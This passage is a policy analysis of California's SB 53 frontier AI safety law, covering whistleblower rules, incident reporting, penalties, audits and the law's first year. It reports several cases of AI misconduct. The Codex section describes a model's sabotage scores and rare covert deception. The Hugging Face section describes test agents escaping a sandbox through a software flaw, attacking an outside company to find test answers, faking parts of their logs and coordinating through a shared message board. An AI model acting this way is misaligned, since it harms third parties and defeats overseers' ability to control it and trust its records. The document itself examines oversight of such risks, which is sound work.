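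LawAI also objects to the level of harm required. A risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who foresees harm can rarely calculate its size, and may stay silent for fear of losing protection. New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. LawAI adds that the state can fine a company only $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules, which would hardly deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Employees can also sue for damages.

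Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises another exclusion in the law, which leaves out risks from lawful federal government activity. She points out that nuclear tests in Nevada were lawful and still killed and injured people. She prefers a proposed federal law that would cover contractors and set no minimum level of harm.

Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, defended the compromise to the Public Press. He said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. He argued that if too many people were protected, the number who might use that protection unfairly "goes really high". Encode wanted to protect the public but also took the companies' concerns about trade secrets seriously.

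His concern about abuse is reasonable, but it is a weak justification for these limits. Both versions protect reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and neither protects leaks to the press. Reports to the state are also exempt from the public records law. The risk of abuse also doesn't justify protecting an employee who tests a model for dangerous abilities but not a contractor who does the same work.

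### Incident reports

Of the report's recommendations, SB 53 most closely follows the one on incident reporting. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public may also send reports, but OES does not have to review those. From 2027, OES must give the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed.

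The 24-hour rule did not come directly from the report. The committee's staff proposed it after comparing SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill that at the time required reports within 72 hours.

The September amendments narrowed the definition of an incident. The July bill would have required a developer to report any theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it works, and to report when a model first reached one of the company's own danger thresholds. Now a theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and reaching a threshold does not count by itself. If a model deceives its developer, that counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

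This partly fits the Working Group's advice to start narrowly and widen later, but the law's annual review does not cover the definition of an incident. The Working Group also valued reports of near misses, and the theft of a model that has not yet hurt anyone is a clear example. LawAI also notes that OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour after a report.

The law also lets OES accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. This gives companies some of the harmonisation that OpenAI requested, but only for incident reports.

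### Companies, harms and penalties

The committee added the $100 million revenue threshold in July after citing the Working Group's warning against relying on compute alone. It took the figure from a proposal by Anthropic. When the threshold rose to $500 million in September, the trade associations argued against the bill by quoting the Working Group's other warning, which was about general measures of company size.

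The law raised the revenue threshold, but it also gave some duties to developers with revenue below $100 million, which had none under the July bill. Every frontier developer must report incidents, follow the whistleblower rules and publish basic information about new models, such as their intended uses. However, the clause on civil penalties names only large frontier developers, so it is unclear what the Attorney General could do if a smaller one ignored its reporting duties.

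The final text also met one of TechNet's objections by limiting most duties to models above the compute threshold, whereas the July bill had covered a large developer's smaller models too. But a model's compute is hard for outsiders to check. In January 2026, LawAI listed OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer, even though Anthropic had described itself as one of the companies the bill would govern.

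The September amendments took away the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a covered developer. The Department of Technology must instead recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the Legislature can ignore them. This arrangement is weaker than the Working Group wanted.

In July the committee widened the definition of catastrophic risk by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Later changes narrowed the definition in other ways. The July bill included cyberattacks that a model assisted, but the law includes only those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. LawAI points out that this excludes an attack that a person directs a model to make, however much harm it does.

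The maximum penalty fell from $10 million in the July version of the bill to $1 million in the final law, but the higher figure had applied only to a repeated, knowing violation that created a serious danger. The July maximum for a first violation of that kind was $1 million. For an unknowing and harmless violation it was $10,000, and a company could avoid the first such penalty by correcting the mistake within 30 days. The final law has a single maximum of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity, and no grace period. The trade associations complained that a company could now be fined $1 million for a paperwork error.

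### The report's influence and the bargaining

The whistleblower protections and CalCompute predate the report, but the report probably explains the timing of the July additions. It is harder to tell whether their content came from the report, because SB 1047 had also required published protocols and incident reports. The annual review of thresholds borrows most clearly from the report. The Working Group compared thresholds by how early a company can know it is covered, how easily anyone can measure this, and whether outsiders can verify it. The law requires the Department of Technology to consider the same three factors.

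Most of the September cuts came from bargaining that included the Governor's office. Encode told CalMatters that the office had helped shape the final amendments (Johnson, *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). In the CalMatters transcript of the 11 September hearing, Wiener says he worked with "stakeholders including the administration", and Adam Billen of Encode attributes the last amendments to negotiations that included the administration. Neither said which changes the Governor's staff had requested, so it is unclear whether the staff asked for the audits to be removed. Wiener's office also told the Public Press that it had talked with TechNet and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance".

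Billen told the committee that the final amendments brought the bill closer to the Working Group's recommendations. The new duties for smaller developers did, and the narrower definition of an incident arguably did, but the changes to outside testing, internal use and the power to update thresholds all moved the bill further from the report.

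## What has the law's first year shown about disclosure without required audits?

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The first public dispute over compliance came five weeks later and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI rates its models under its published Preparedness Framework. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, a rating for models that could remove existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the framework requires special safeguards meant to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did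 not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. If that is right, OpenAI broke its own framework, and SB 53 makes doing so a violation of state law.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it published with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy in its tests and that its internal experts agreed, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before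 releasing the model.

Calvin sided with the watchdog. He wrote on X that "it looks like OpenAI is saying that the criteria was ambiguous" rather than admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. He added that, from reading the documents, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". His point about updating matters because SB 53 would have let OpenAI weaken its framework if it did so openly.

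OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report in question, contains support for both sides. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model's hacking ability was High, but it took the cautious view because it could not rule this out. It was also uncertain about the model's autonomy, but took the less cautious view there. The model completed 80 percent of the attack scenarios in OpenAI's simulated networks, compared with 53 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model could not solve any of the challenges in a separate benchmark of multi-stage attacks.

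Another outside tester, Apollo Research, examined the kind of behaviour that the disputed safeguards are meant to prevent. When told to sabotage another model, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, against 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It covertly deceived people in rare cases. These were short tasks in a simple setting, so they don't show that the model would attempt sabotage unprompted or get away with it. Apollo still thought the results might weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to do harm.

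Irregular and Apollo tested the model, not OpenAI's compliance with its framework, and SB 53 does not require an independent check of compliance. The audits that Wiener dropped from the bill would have covered unclear passages like this one, but they would not have started until 2030, too late to settle this dispute.

Publication allowed outsiders to compare OpenAI's promise with its conduct. This was only partly due to SB 53, since OpenAI was already publishing system cards before the law took effect. The law's main contribution was to make it a violation for OpenAI to break that promise, for which the Attorney General can seek a penalty. His office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation, and it does not seem to have taken any public action over GPT-5.3-Codex since.

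### The attack on Hugging Face

A more serious failure at OpenAI became public in July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetches software packages. They exploited an unknown flaw in that service, reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI said they were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing.

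SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this, according to the state. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reported that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, and this one caused none of these. KQED also cites the law's exclusion for safety evaluations, but that is a weaker explanation because the exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI was testing hacking, and the agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

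The public therefore learned of the attack from the two companies. OpenAI then gave access to investigators from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI limited their investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the incident.

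Calvin told KQED in July that the attack was "a really remarkable and, I think, fair to say scary event". In September he told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". He said there was still "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". Investigators who need a company's permission will often face such limits, and an auditor with a legal right to the company's records would be in a stronger position.

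He made his clearest 2026 remark on audits in the same interview. If SB 1047 had passed, he said, "we could have started to work around things like setting up mandatory audits", and companies would have had to take more measures to prevent loss of control. He is right about the audits, which SB 1047 would have required from 2026. Whether they would have prevented the attack is much less certain, because an annual compliance audit could easily miss an unknown flaw in one internal service. SB 1047's ban on using unreasonably dangerous models also exempted evaluation, which OpenAI was doing.

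Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Since the attack, OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, has called for SB 53 to be stronger. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

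This time the state did act. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August, served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued in November (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, yet for weeks ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. A subpoena may reach records that METR and Redwood could not examine, but Bonta issued it only after the models had attacked another company.

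### The Carnegie Endowment's study

In November the Carnegie Endowment published a long guide to putting SB 53 into practice. Several of its writers had worked on the 2025 report, including Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic. Another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These ties give the group unusual practical knowledge, but some of its members now work for companies that the law regulates.

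In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law's basic design. They argue that SB 53's "trust but verify" approach eases the Working Group's evidence dilemma by producing evidence for later policy. They consider the approach a critical first step and note that New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks.

They also want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. They expect incidents where models exploit unknown software flaws or enter outside databases to become more frequent and more consequential. Much will depend on the state's early choices, such as which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials sort incident reports.

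The study also warns about recursive self-improvement, which it defines as AI fully automating AI research and development. This could cause an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in AI capability, and the study says California will need to respond to the new problems this raises. SB 53 is poorly suited to this case because a model that does AI research could create risks before its release, when the state would have to rely mainly on the developer's confidential summaries.

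### Is disclosure enough?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that SB 53 is a good first step for a state but "woefully inadequate" for the country. It identified four gaps:

- **Verification:** nobody systematically checks compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.
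- **Standards:** a company could say that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant.
- **Updating:** no agency can change the law's coverage. California's legislature can amend its laws quickly, but Congress may take years.
- **Emergencies:** a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty under the law to reduce it.

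The group supported its first point by quoting the Working Group's statement that "Transparency alone is insufficient". It also quoted Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". The Codex dispute supports the argument about verification, since the public still has no authoritative answer to whether OpenAI followed its framework. The argument about emergencies needs a small qualification, because a company that promises in its framework to reduce a risk must keep that promise as long as the promise stays in the framework.

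In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, John Bailey argues that required transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is close to the Carnegie argument. It is a good reason not to write today's safety techniques into law, but a weaker reason to leave out audits, because an auditor can check a company against whatever framework it currently has.

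The argument that disclosure produces evidence for later policy has had mixed support so far. The Codex dispute showed that vague wording in a framework can make compliance hard to judge, and legislators can use that lesson when they revise the law. But the most important evidence of the year, the attack on Hugging Face, came from outside SB 53's reporting system. A law meant to inform later policy should define incidents in a way that covers an event like that one.

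### Audits in other states and in Washington

New York and Illinois have followed California's model. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. OpenAI supports them as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

Illinois is the only one of the three to require outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. The law also sets rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

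The trade group NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) called compliance with the audit requirement impossible because there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing the safety of frontier models. This is a serious difficulty, but the law allows about eighteen months to prepare, and a requirement gives people a reason to develop the missing methods. The objection is also weaker against checking whether a company kept its promises than against judging whether a model is safe. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the Illinois auditors will check promises, measuring each company against its own framework. A company with a weak framework could pass. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside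 assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

California has started to build an auditing profession without requiring developers to use it. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, SB 813 has a state agency convene groups to write standards for outside verifiers, while AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from conducting an AI audit. Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that Newsom also asked a group of experts whether evaluators should have to work inside the leading companies. Johnson noted that evaluators who audit on behalf of the developers may have conflicts of interest.

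The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) described an agreement between the White House and leading AI companies as a path towards self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", though it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. According to Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so a company may have to choose its auditor before seeing them. The commitments are voluntary, so missing the deadline would not by itself break any law. But if a developer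 covered by SB 53 wrote the promise into its frontier AI framework, California could enforce it until the company changed the framework.
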